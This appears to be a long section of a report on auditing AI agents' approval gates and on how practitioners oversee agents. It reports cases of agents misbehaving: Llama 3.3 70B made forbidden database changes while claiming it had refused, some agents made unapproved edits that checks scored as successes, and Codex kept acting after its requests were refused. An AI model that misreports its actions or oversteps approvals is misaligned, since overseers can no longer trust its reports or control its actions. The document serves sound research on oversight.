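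An auditor with access to the code can check whether an approval gate exists. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check to rate an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes", with each rating applying to one released version. It rates 40 capabilities, such as limiting how long a run can last, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Iteparately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation (weakest) to independent testing (strongest).

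An agent can earn up to two stripes on the basis of its documents and code. For more than two, its developers have to demonstrate the main safety behaviours in actual runs, partly because a setting may switch off an approval step in production even though the step is in the code.

In October 2026 the researchers applied the scale to 30 public agent projects without running any of them. Three instances of the AI model Claude judged each project from a selection of its files. Seventeen projects earned one stripe and one earned two. The judges could not place the other 12 because they had not seen the files they needed.

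The table shows the items most relevant to approval and tracing. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Capability | Adequate or better | Weak or absent | Not assessed | Judges' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person or a limit controls consequential actions | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Someone outside can interrupt a run | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
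| The agent checks that an action worked | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0.87 |
| Errors come to light | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Someone can inspect a run afterwards | 17 | 8 | 5 | 0.83 |

Half of the projects had weak or no control over consequential actions. When one judge found a shortfall in this control, another agreed 82% of the time.

The result for errors is much less reliable. Almost every project passed, so a few disagreements lower alpha a lot. But the judges also disagreed about which projects fell short. When one found a shortfall, another agreed only 25% of the time.

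The standard for passing was also low, since a project could pass by logging errors without telling the user. If the retailer's payment system timed out, an agent could log the error, tell the customer that her money was on its way, and still be rated adequate. In the next version, Naik and colleagues plan to require projects to tell the user or the calling program what was and wasn't done.

The levels also depended heavily on which files the judges saw. New judges gave 27 of 30 projects the same level when they read the same files, but only 11 of 22 when the selection of files changed as well, which is no better than chance. In a typical project, the judges saw about 11 of the about 130 text files in the part under assessment. Whenever they failed to rate a capability that could decide the level, the missing material was in the project but not in their selection.

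An auditor at the retailer can avoid this problem by starting from the payment tool and finding every part of the code that can call it. That takes more work than reading the files whose names mention approval, but it would reveal a second route that reaches the payment system without going through the gate.

The auditor also needs the production settings. Six of the seven agent frameworks in the sample failed the safety requirements for two stripes. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard they include is off by default. One such safeguard is LangGraph's approval function. A retailer that built its agent with LangGraph might have switched it on, but an auditor could not learn that from LangGraph's public code.

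The scale is more useful as a checklist than as a grade. Its developers did the assessment themselves and changed the rules after seeing results on the same 30 projects. Under the earlier rules, 26 projects would have had one stripe and four would have had two. Nobody has yet shown that agents with more stripes fail less often.

### Writing "unknown" where nobody can check

Some conditions can't be checked from outside, especially when the retailer rents its agent. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) proposes a "readiness contract", a list of observable conditions that an agent must meet before people rely on it. The idea came from the legal department of an aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent for sensitive work. Nobody could answer when someone asked how they would find out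 if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted.

Their example, published in July 2026, is an agent that extracts information from technical documents. The contract requires the agent to have reachable sources, searches that return current material, working tools, complete output, and a responsible owner. The retailer could adapt these five conditions and add one about the model. The results below are invented.

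| Condition | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources are reachable | Look up a known order and open the refund policy | Ready |
| Information is current | Ask for the return period and compare it with the policy | Not ready: the agent gives last year's period |
| Tools work | Refund €1 on a copy of the payment system | Ready |
| Output is complete | Look for the product, amount and reference number in the reply | Ready |
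| Someone is responsible | Contact the named owner and a deputy | Ready |
| The model version is fixed | Ask the supplier for its version records | Unknown: no records received |

If the form offered only "pass" and "fail", somebody would probably pass the last condition because nothing seemed wrong. Marking it "unknown" makes the retailer decide whether to insist on the records, accept the risk in writing, or keep human approval on all refunds until the supplier provides the records.

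Levy and Berger built an AI auditor that applies such contracts and tested it on six scenarios. It reported a missing source document as a confirmed fault. When it couldn't establish how recent a source was, it answered "unknown", and when it couldn't inspect an agent's private settings, it listed the evidence it would need. All six decisions matched the expected answers, but the researchers had written both the answers and the scenarios. The auditor is itself a language model and can fail in the same ways as the agents it checks.

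An agent could meet every condition in the table and still pay a refund that an employee had rejected. To rule that out, someone has to reject a refund and check whether the agent pays it anyway.

### Approving and rejecting the same request

In November 2026, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, published an audit that tests whether a person's decision controls what an agent does. At the retailer, one of its tests would work like this:

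1. The auditor prepares a case in which the agent has asked to refund €240 for a damaged coffee machine, and saves the state of the conversation, the orders and the payment system.
2. In one copy, an employee approves the refund. In another copy, identical up to that point, an employee rejects it.
3. The agent continues in both copies for a fixed maximum number of turns.
4. Software checks the records of both copies to see whether the refund took place. The agent's closing message does not count as evidence.

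Since the copies are the same up to the decision, the auditor can compare directly how the agent responds to each answer. The agent has two obligations. After a rejection, the forbidden effect must not occur, and it counts as a breach even if the agent reverses it later. After an approval, the agent must complete every approved action that is still possible and whose conditions still hold. If A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises and C is the set that the records show as complete, the unfinished work is

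A \ C, the actions in A that are not in C.

Apart from actions that have become impossible or whose conditions no longer hold, this set should be empty by the end of the run.

Testing only one obligation would let a useless agent pass, as two simple programs in the audit demonstrated.

| Program | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
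| Always acts | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| What the retailer wants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A single run can also test both obligations. If an employee approves one cancellation but rejects another, the agent has to cancel the first order and leave the second alone.

GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 cases from a simulated online shop. Together they completed 293 of 300 approved cases (97.7%) and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. With 100 rejections per model, these results are still consistent with a model carrying out up to about 3.7% of rejected actions.

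In several of the seven unfinished cases, GPT-6.1 Sol asked the user again. In one, it cancelled an order and then asked for approval of a second cancellation, which the user had already approved. In another, it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. Asking again was sometimes reasonable, for instance when an exchange involved a price difference that the customer didn't yet know about. The researchers still counted such cases as unfinished but separated them from plain omissions.

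In a larger set of 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models completed 97.9%. Another test added a running list of what the user had approved and what the agent had done. With the list, each model completed all 150 runs on a subset of 30 tasks. The improvement was too small to be statistically significant, since the models already completed most of these runs without the list.

Much larger losses occurred in the harness, the software around the model. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed paused runs. It had saved the approval and the business data, but it did not put the approved step back in the queue if the run had paused at certain branching points. It blocked all 672 rejected actions, so an audit that tested only rejections would have missed this failure. After the researchers repaired a copy of the code, the repaired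 copy carried out all 672 approved actions.

The saved state survived this fault, whereas in the lost runs that Mastouri and colleagues found in LangGraph systems, a restart could erase it. An investigator at the retailer would find the employee's approval in the log, but no error message and no refund.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in another way. When an agent asked to cancel two orders in parallel and the user approved both in one reply, the software carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks tested, with each of the three models, but approvals sent in separate replies worked.

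Another framework, Agno, acted on outdated approvals. In a simulated bank, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went ahead in all four runs for each model. At the retailer, an employee might approve a refund, and the customer's bank might then return the money through a card dispute before the agent resumes. If the agent didn't check again, the customer would receive the money twice. The payment tool should therefore check the conditions immediately before it pays.

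The researchers also tested public workflows made with n8n, a tool for connecting ready-made steps into a process. They could compare the effects of approval and rejection in 59 workflows. Rejection stopped the action in 55 of them, but the other four carried it out anyway.

Three of the four had an approval step but never checked the reviewer's answer, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post whatever the reviewer decided. The fourth detected the rejection but recorded the status as "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

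All four would pass a code inspection that only checked whether a gate was present. A supplier's claim that its product includes human approval may therefore be true even if the gate does nothing.

When a test fails, the auditor looks for the cause at the earliest mismatch among the decision, the model's tool calls, the actions the harness started and the final effects. If the model never requested an approved action, the fault is in how it interpreted or remembered the decision. If the model requested the action but nothing happened, the harness lost the request. If an action took place after a rejection, some part of the process failed to apply the rejection. This is much easier than diagnosing an ordinary failed run, because the auditor knows what the decision was and what should have followed.

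### What the selected cases cannot show

Deng and colleagues make clear that none of these results measures how often approval fails in practice. The cases they chose for the models were likely to cause trouble. Of the 5,606 workflows in the collection they used, only 267 contained a built-in pause. The researchers selected 100 whose approval paths they could interpret and then had to exclude 41, leaving 59. The four failures are 6.8% of those 59, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 16.2%, but the interval covers only chance variation, not the effects of selection. People may also publish workflows as examples and never use them in a business.

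The CrewAI figure is even less like a failure rate. The 672 approved runs repeated 42 proposals under different conditions, and the fault appeared only at certain kinds of pause. The 50% therefore probably reflects how often the tests included those pauses. A company might lose anywhere from none to all of its approvals, depending on how often its agent pauses in those ways. Agents built with LangGraph and OpenAI's toolkit completed the approved actions in smaller comparison tests.

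The audit shows that these faults exist and how they arise. A retailer using one of the affected versions can therefore repeat the relevant test on its own system to check for the fault, without knowing how common it is elsewhere.

### Why one clean run proves little

A software fault like CrewAI's tends to recur whenever the same conditions do. A model's mistakes are less predictable, because it can respond differently to identical input. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured the resulting damage in 2,128 runs by nine models on simulated customer-service and IT-support tasks. Each run started from a fresh copy of the database. Software compared the whole database before and after the run, and counted as damage any unauthorised change that could not be properly undone.

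The main task, published with the rest in August 2026, required the agent to stop before a change that needed a review board's approval. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused damage in 4 of 32 runs. If its true damage rate is 12.5%, the formula used for Utah's faultless cases gives an 87.5% chance that one run is clean and about a 34% chance that eight in a row are. The table shows the same calculation for other models and for a hypothetical agent with a 1% damage rate.

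| Agent | Damaging runs | Chance that 1 run is clean | Chance that 8 are clean | Chance that 20 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 63% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 26% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 60% | 28% |
| Invented agent | 1 in 100 | 99% | 92% | 82% |

An auditor would need 23 runs to have less than a 5% chance of missing DeepSeek's problem, and 18 for Opus 4.6. These numbers are approximate, because 32 runs are too few to measure precisely how often each problem occurs. For DeepSeek, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3.5% to 29%, so its chance of passing eight runs could be from 6% to 75%.

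No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the development phase, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. In a later test with models that Khurdi had set aside, the average was 57.5%, but across only five combinations.

Khurdi calls a passed safety test "a coin-flip observation, not a property of the model". This is a slight overstatement, since twenty clean runs are good evidence against a rate like gpt-oss-120b's. But it is accurate for a supplier's demonstration, where the customer usually sees one successful run.

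The way the auditor detects damage matters as much as the number of runs. One older model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused. An auditor who read only its messages would have recorded those runs as safe refusals. The test environment's checks also missed damage, because they covered only the fields relevant to the goal. On the main task, the three set-aside models caused damage in 20 runs, and the checks scored 18 of them as successes. In those 18, the agent left the status of the change alone but altered something else, such as its description or the plan for carrying it out.

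Those 18 runs are also a reason to read the damage rates carefully, because editing a plan without permission is a breach but may do less harm than carrying out an unapproved change. Khurdi also designed the tasks to provoke damage often enough to study, used a single test environment, and tested models that are now one or more generations old. The rates don't predict how often a refund agent will cause damage, but the arithmetic applies to any agent whose mistakes vary from run to run.

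### What the retailer should run

The two audits seem to conflict on whether models respect approval. Deng and colleagues found no case among 300 in which an agent carried out a rejected action, while Khurdi found that at least one model in each of six families broke the rules of a task with an approval gate. The audits tested different models in different situations. In Deng and colleagues' rejection tests, a person explicitly refused the action, whereas Khurdi's task required the agent to recognise that it should stop because nobody had approved it. Agents may be better at obeying a refusal than at waiting for permission.

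The retailer should therefore add a third version of each test, in which the employee doesn't answer. The agent passes if it pays after approval and doesn't pay after rejection or while the request is open. With ten kinds of refund, three responses and 23 runs of each combination, the audit needs 690 runs. Software can run them on copies of the retailer's systems and compare the payments with the decisions, so most of the human work is choosing the cases.

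The test cases should cover the agent's known weak points, such as a customer with two recent orders, two refunds awaiting approval at once, a restart before the employee answers, and a refund whose conditions change while it waits. The auditor should check the whole order database as well as the payment, because an agent that refunds the right coffee machine but also cancels the customer's next order fails the audit.

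Twenty-three clean runs of a case would still not rule out an error rate of several per cent, just as 100 faultless prescriptions don't prove Utah's acne AI safe. Naik and colleagues require at least five clean repetitions of each scenario to demonstrate a safety behaviour, but an agent that causes damage in 12.5% of runs would pass five in a row about half the time. More runs help, but for the most serious actions the retailer can do better by changing the design.

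If the payment tool itself refuses any large refund without a valid approval, the model can't cause that breach even if it behaves differently on the next run. The auditor can then concentrate on testing a small piece of ordinary code and trying to get around it, instead of estimating a rare tendency in a language model. Khurdi similarly argues for checking each action when it takes effect, since no audit before release can list every task on which an agent will fail.

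### Who audits, and what they can see

The retailer's developers could run all these tests themselves, but they chose the design and want to release it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor depends on the same technology as the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

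On **control**, a review by the developers themselves scores 0, one by a second team under the same management scores 1, and one by an outside firm that the audited company pays scores 2. For the top grade, someone other than the audited company must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. Payment is also a problem in auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay and on the alternatives.

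**Shared technology** matters when an AI system does the auditing. If the refund agent and the auditor use the same model, both may take "my last order" to mean the most recent one, and the auditor will approve the mistake. Adding more copies of the same auditor helps little. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n auditors are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than two. This is a concern for AgentStripes, whose three judges were almost always the same model, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. A script that compares database records avoids the problem. So does a person who repeats the check, although people and AI systems can still find the same cases difficult.

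The grade for **evidence** depends on who could have changed it. The agent's own account scores 0. A log that the agent can't alter but its operator can scores 1. Linking the log's entries with codes may not raise the score, because an operator that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later code. The operator could prevent this by giving the latest code to an outside party each day. The top grade requires protected hardware that certifies the records as it produces them, so that nobody can invent them.

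Suppose the retailer hires an outside firm, which uses the agent's own model to read a log that the retailer's developers control. The firm scores 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so the audit scores 0. If the firm replaces the AI reader with a script, the audit's score rises to 1, and the log becomes the weak point. The firm could then get the refund records directly from the payment company, because neither the agent nor the developers can edit those records.

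The grades identify the weakest part of an audit but do not measure how many faults it will find. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, in a setting they describe, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. But they assumed rather than measured the main values behind that figure, such as how often the auditor and the agent fail together.

**Access** is necessary as well as independence. An independent firm can't audit the gate from the supplier's brochure alone, and a developer with full access may still overlook an inconvenient result. To run the tests above, an auditor needs a working copy of the agent with its production settings, permission to approve and reject requests, the log of every component, and the records of the outside systems. A retailer that rents its agent should put these rights in the contract, because a supplier has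 less reason to grant them once the customer has paid. These rights also help if outsiders later have to investigate an incident.

Genuine evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a web page checker that stopped reading each page after about eight megabytes. Its record of a longer page was accurate and protected against tampering, but covered only the beginning. They recommend stating, for every important record, whether the observation finished, which cases it came from and what the auditor left out.

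For the refund agent, the auditor might report that all 690 runs finished, that the ten kinds of refund came from last year's complaints, and that the tests left out gift cards because the copy of the payment system didn't support them. The retailer could then release the agent for the kinds of refund tested and send every gift-card refund to an employee.

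## Asking practitioners through interviews and surveys

The retailer's audit tested whether its agent obeys an employee's decision. It could not show how other companies choose their gates, or why an employee reads one request carefully and clicks through the next. Researchers usually study these questions by asking the people who do the work.

Three recent studies questioned practitioners about agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked teams that build agents how they limit and check them. The other two studies focused on people who use agents to develop software. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers about how they supervise an agent in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners when they grant an agent permission to act and when they refuse in *Let the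 Agent Do It?*.

| | Pan and colleagues | Dhanorkar and colleagues | Salerno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20 teams | 17 developers | 18 practitioners |
| Survey responses | 306, of which 86 concern agents in use | None | 115, of which 107 cover permissions |
| Interview dates | April to November 2025 | July and August 2025 | June to August 2026 |
| Field | 26 fields, led by technology, finance and corporate services | Software | Software |

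### How researchers conduct such a study

A random sample of everyone who works with agents would be ideal, but nobody has a list to draw it from, so researchers start with people they know (convenience sampling) and screen them for relevant experience. Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, accepted only developers who used agents for professional work at least weekly. Researchers often then ask participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). This reaches people who would ignore a stranger's email, but acquaintances tend to work for similar companies and use similar tools, and recruiting more of them doesn't correct that bias.

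The interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning the researcher prepares a list of topics but can follow up on anything unexpected. Pan and colleagues had 11 topics, including how each team measured success and how much of the work it had automated. Two to five researchers with no ties to the company took part in each interview.

The next step is coding, in which researchers label each relevant passage and then group the labels. Suppose one of the retailer's employees says, "When thirty are waiting, I only look at the amount." A researcher might label this "long queue" and "checks amount only", and later place "long queue" in a group of reasons for less careful review. Another researcher might choose different labels, so it helps if several people code the same material. At least three researchers independently coded the notes of each interview in Pan and colleagues' study. In Salerno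 and colleagues' study, a third researcher independently recoded only two of the 18 transcripts.

Interviewers often stop when new interviews no longer produce new codes, a point called saturation. Salerno and colleagues found few new codes after their twelfth interview and none in the last two. Interviews 13 to 15 were the first with people working in China, so the codes apparently applied in a new setting too. But all 18 participants worked in software, so the retailer can't infer from their answers what an employee who approves refunds would say.

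Because a few interviews can't establish how common a practice is, researchers may follow them with a survey. Salerno and colleagues turned the codes from their interviews into answer options, tested the questionnaire on three doctoral students and added a question to catch people who weren't reading. Respondents could therefore choose mainly among things the 18 interviewees had mentioned. A field for other answers drew only 21 responses across seven questions.

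### What teams say about agents in production

The 20 agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews already served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. Their tasks included processing insurance claims, answering employees' questions and diagnosing faults in computer systems. For 16 of the agents, the team had set the order of steps beforehand. One insurance agent looks up the customer's coverage, then reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to complete each step, but it can't skip or reorder the steps.

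Most teams also limited what an agent could change. Six gave it read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. The retailer's price agent likewise only drafts.

Three teams kept their agents in sandboxes. One agent moves old code to a newer version of a program. It changes and tests the code in a copy of the system, and the changes reach the real system only after software has verified them. For agents that deal with people outside the company, teams used fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps. Pan and colleagues don't say how many teams did this or which steps required approval.

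The interviews also show why teams relied on people. A programming agent's work can be compiled and tested within minutes, but the insurance team learned of some mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delayed a patient's treatment. With feedback that slow, it makes sense for an expert to check the work first. To save the experts' time, two teams had a language model rate its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed only the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others.

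Pan and colleagues' survey adds numbers, though the confidence intervals don't cover bias in who responded.

| Result for agents in use | Answers | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 60 | 68% | 56–79% |
| Runs at most four steps before it needs user input | 60 | 47% | 35–59% |
| Team uses manual evaluation | 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
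| Team uses a language model as a judge | 31 | 52% | 35–68% |
| Team ranks core technical performance first | 29 | 38% | 23–56% |
| Team ranks compliance and user trust first | 29 | 17% | 8–35% |
| Team ranks transparency and governance first | 29 | 3% | 1–17% |

Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent can take "until user input is required", so the 68% covers any stop for user input, not only stops for human approval. An agent that answers a question in three steps and waits for the next question counts the same as one that stops for approval after three steps. The "user" could also be another program, although that was true of only 8% of the agents in use.

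The paper's abstract overstates the evaluation result by describing 74% of the agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their agent's output, without saying which mattered most, and 39% ticked both human checks and checks by a language model. The manual methods also included deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, which a team might do only before release.

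Only one of 29 respondents ranked transparency and governance first, but some who care about tracing failures may have chosen data and model integrity, where the questionnaire put version tracking "for auditability". Compliance was the first choice of 17%, close to the 20% expected from an even split among the five categories. The paper presents the result as a ranking of challenges, although respondents sorted the categories by importance. A team could consider compliance important but no longer difficult, or difficult but another team's responsibility.

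Every question was optional, so only 111 of the 306 respondents said how far their agent had progressed. About a third of the 86 answered the questions on evaluation and priorities, because respondents could finish the survey before reaching them. Those who answered may have been the most interested in the subject.

A plain-language summary of *Measuring Agents in Production* concludes that "the best agents are deliberately simple". The study can't establish this because it covers only agents that reached users. Of those agents, 68% ran at most ten steps before needing input, but if the same share of abandoned agents did too, the limit would have made no difference to success. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects, the agents ran more steps before needing input. The researchers believe teams tightened the limits before release. That may be so, but some of those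 projects were never meant for release and had no reason to be cautious.

The data are also a year old. The interviewed teams used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1. At METR's doubling rate, the tasks that models can complete have become about ten times longer since then. Teams may now permit longer runs, but an insurer that learns of mistakes months later still has the same reason to involve an expert. Better models also won't necessarily make updates easy. One team kept old models running because newer ones broke its agent's workflow.

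### How developers supervise agents day to day

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers supervised agents at four points in the work. Before assigning a task, developers restricted the agent, for example by listing files it must never delete (a priori control). They planned the work with it, often splitting a large task into pieces they could test separately (co-planning). They could watch while it ran and interrupt if necessary (real-time monitoring). Afterwards they reviewed the result (post hoc review).

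The researchers asked participants what they did before, during and after a run, and they acknowledge that these questions helped shape the categories. Even so, the interviews capture supervision that a log of approvals would miss. A developer who spends half an hour agreeing on a plan may have supervised the agent even if they approve every later action.

Developers rarely watched an agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning during a run, and they noticed problems from indirect signs such as an unusually long wait. One said correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and finished quickly. If so, the finding may not apply to agents that now work for hours.

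A year later, 69% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. This is compatible with the earlier interviews, since people can step in when a problem becomes obvious even if they don't watch the whole run.

Reviewing the finished work took so much effort that developers relied on shortcuts. The last column gives the kind of mistake each shortcut could let through.

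| Shortcut | Example from the interviews | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as proof of what the agent did | A developer reads the plan and ignores the steps in between | A departure from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof of correct code | A developer reviews test results instead of the code | A fault that no test covers |
| Skim | A developer glances over the changes and the agent's summary | A small error in a long change |
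| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A developer releases a feature in a language learned within the past month | A mistake that only an expert would recognise |

The first shortcut is the most worrying for tracing failures. Suppose the refund agent's plan reads "refund the kettle", but its tool call contains the order number of the coffee machine. A reviewer who accepts the plan as a record of the work has no reason to check the tool call, and an investigator who does the same will look for the error in the wrong place.

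Relying on tests can fail too, as the earlier experiment with hidden defects showed. But Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded only what people said they did. They did not measure how many mistakes each shortcut let through, or whether the time saved was worth it.

Whether a shortcut in checking an agent's work is reasonable depends on the setting. One participant read and approved every line when the code belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstration. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when their outputs matched, although both could make the same mistake.

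Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Dhanorkar and colleagues hadn't planned this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The 12 belonged to separate teams, and the other five described experiences similar to theirs, though five people are too few to reveal most differences between companies. Microsoft also sells a programming agent, GitHub Copilot, which might make its employees more enthusiastic about agents or less willing to criticise them. Most participants worked for wealthy technology companies, where the cost of running an agent hardly affected how they supervised it.

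The researchers chose experienced developers partly because they expected less experienced people to find supervision even harder. This is plausible for programming, but there are other kinds of expertise. An employee who has handled returns for ten years may know nothing about language models and still immediately notice a refund for the wrong appliance.

### What makes people grant or refuse permission

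Salerno and colleagues asked about individual permission requests, such as a request to run a command or change a file. The percentages below come from the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

| Respondents' answer | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | The agent only reads | 98% |
| More likely to grant | The agent works in an isolated or controlled environment | 82% |
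| More likely to grant | The access has clear limits | 81% |
| More likely to grant | They trust the tool or its supplier | 57% |
| More likely to grant | Safeguards restrict risky actions | 55% |
| Less likely to grant | The agent wants to delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to grant | The request does not fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
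| Would never grant | Full administrator rights | 56% |
| Would never grant | Deletion of files | 23% |

The interviews help explain these answers. One participant's agent asked to delete an entire hard drive, even though the agent was confined to a restricted environment. This participant questions every deletion, prefers to do necessary ones by hand, and keeps backups so that mistakes can be reversed. Others declined requests that seemed unrelated to the task, whatever the type of action, so a rule based only on action type couldn't reproduce their decisions.

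Nearly all respondents said they were more likely to allow reading, not that they always would, and most would never let an agent read sensitive data. Reading can also be the first step of a leak, as the replayed attacks showed.

Permissions also did not always match what people intended. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects as well. The agent had stayed within its permissions but gone beyond the task, so the error would not be visible in a log that recorded only permissions.

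In another case, a participant refused several requests from the programming agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the participant couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting an action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an employee at the retailer who rejected the €240 refund because they wanted no compensation given at all might find that the agent had sent a €240 voucher.

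About 48% of respondents said they read the approval requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could select several answers). They were more careful when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges (77%) or was unexpected (64%). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline described reading nothing, testing the result and releasing it.

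Yet in another part of the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. The difference of 22 percentage points could reflect the wording, since someone might pay attention to what an agent can access without reading every request. Still, reporting only the 70% figure would give a misleading picture of these respondents.

About 58% of respondents wanted lasting information or audit logs, while 42% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These answers are compatible if people want logs to consult when something goes wrong. In that case, the retailer should make its records easy to search and not count on anyone reading them daily.

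The respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums about software and agents. People with strong opinions on permissions may have been more likely to take part. More than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Salerno and colleagues kept the survey short by not asking about seniority, company size or choice of tool, so they can't tell whether juniors approve differently from seniors. Most of the decisions also concerned the participants' own work. A retailer's employee deciding about a customer's money may be stricter because of a manager or more generous because the customer is waiting.

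### Self-report and behaviour

Salerno and colleagues asked all 115 survey respondents how well they understood what agents do, and 73% claimed full understanding, 24% partial understanding and about 1% none. Almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

Differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. About 61% of survey respondents had used AI assistants for at least a year, compared with eight of the 18 interviewees (44%). The format may matter more. Survey respondents can select "full understanding" without having to explain the agent's behaviour. When interviewers asked how the agent decides when to request permission, several participants realised that they knew only what they could see on the screen. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly.

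About 63% of the survey's respondents sometimes doubted that an agent had taken the actions it claimed. Since 73% reported full understanding, at least 41 of the 115 people must have given both answers. They may understand how an agent works in general but be unsure what it did in a particular run, which is what an investigator needs to know.

Answers about future decisions are also uncertain. In the survey, 59% said they would never let an agent see email or other personal information. In Yan's experiment, only ten of 35 people chose "never" for private information when they wrote rules for a simulated day. Yan's participants did not work in software, so the comparison is rough, but people may choose "never" more readily when the choice has no consequences. Logs of real approvals can't settle this alone, because they show that someone clicked, but not whether that person read the request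 or why they clicked.

People can misjudge their own work, as a randomised trial of AI use showed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased by 19%.

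The slowdown is a historical result, measured with tools available between February and June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR, which ran the trial, began a new one in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new trial's data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

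The second trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

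The real benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. So a randomised trial can suffer from selection too, when the participants decide which tasks enter it. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long the original task had taken.

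A fixed task avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, researchers gave everyone the same program to speed up and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to avoid the study or withhold a task. However, the pilot compares two models on one task and doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

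Surveys cost much less than trials, but small changes in wording can alter the result. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the benefits of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the *value* of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's phrasing, and their *speed* by 3. For example, someone might use AI to build an attractive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may not be worth much.

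METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample could be unusual in other ways.

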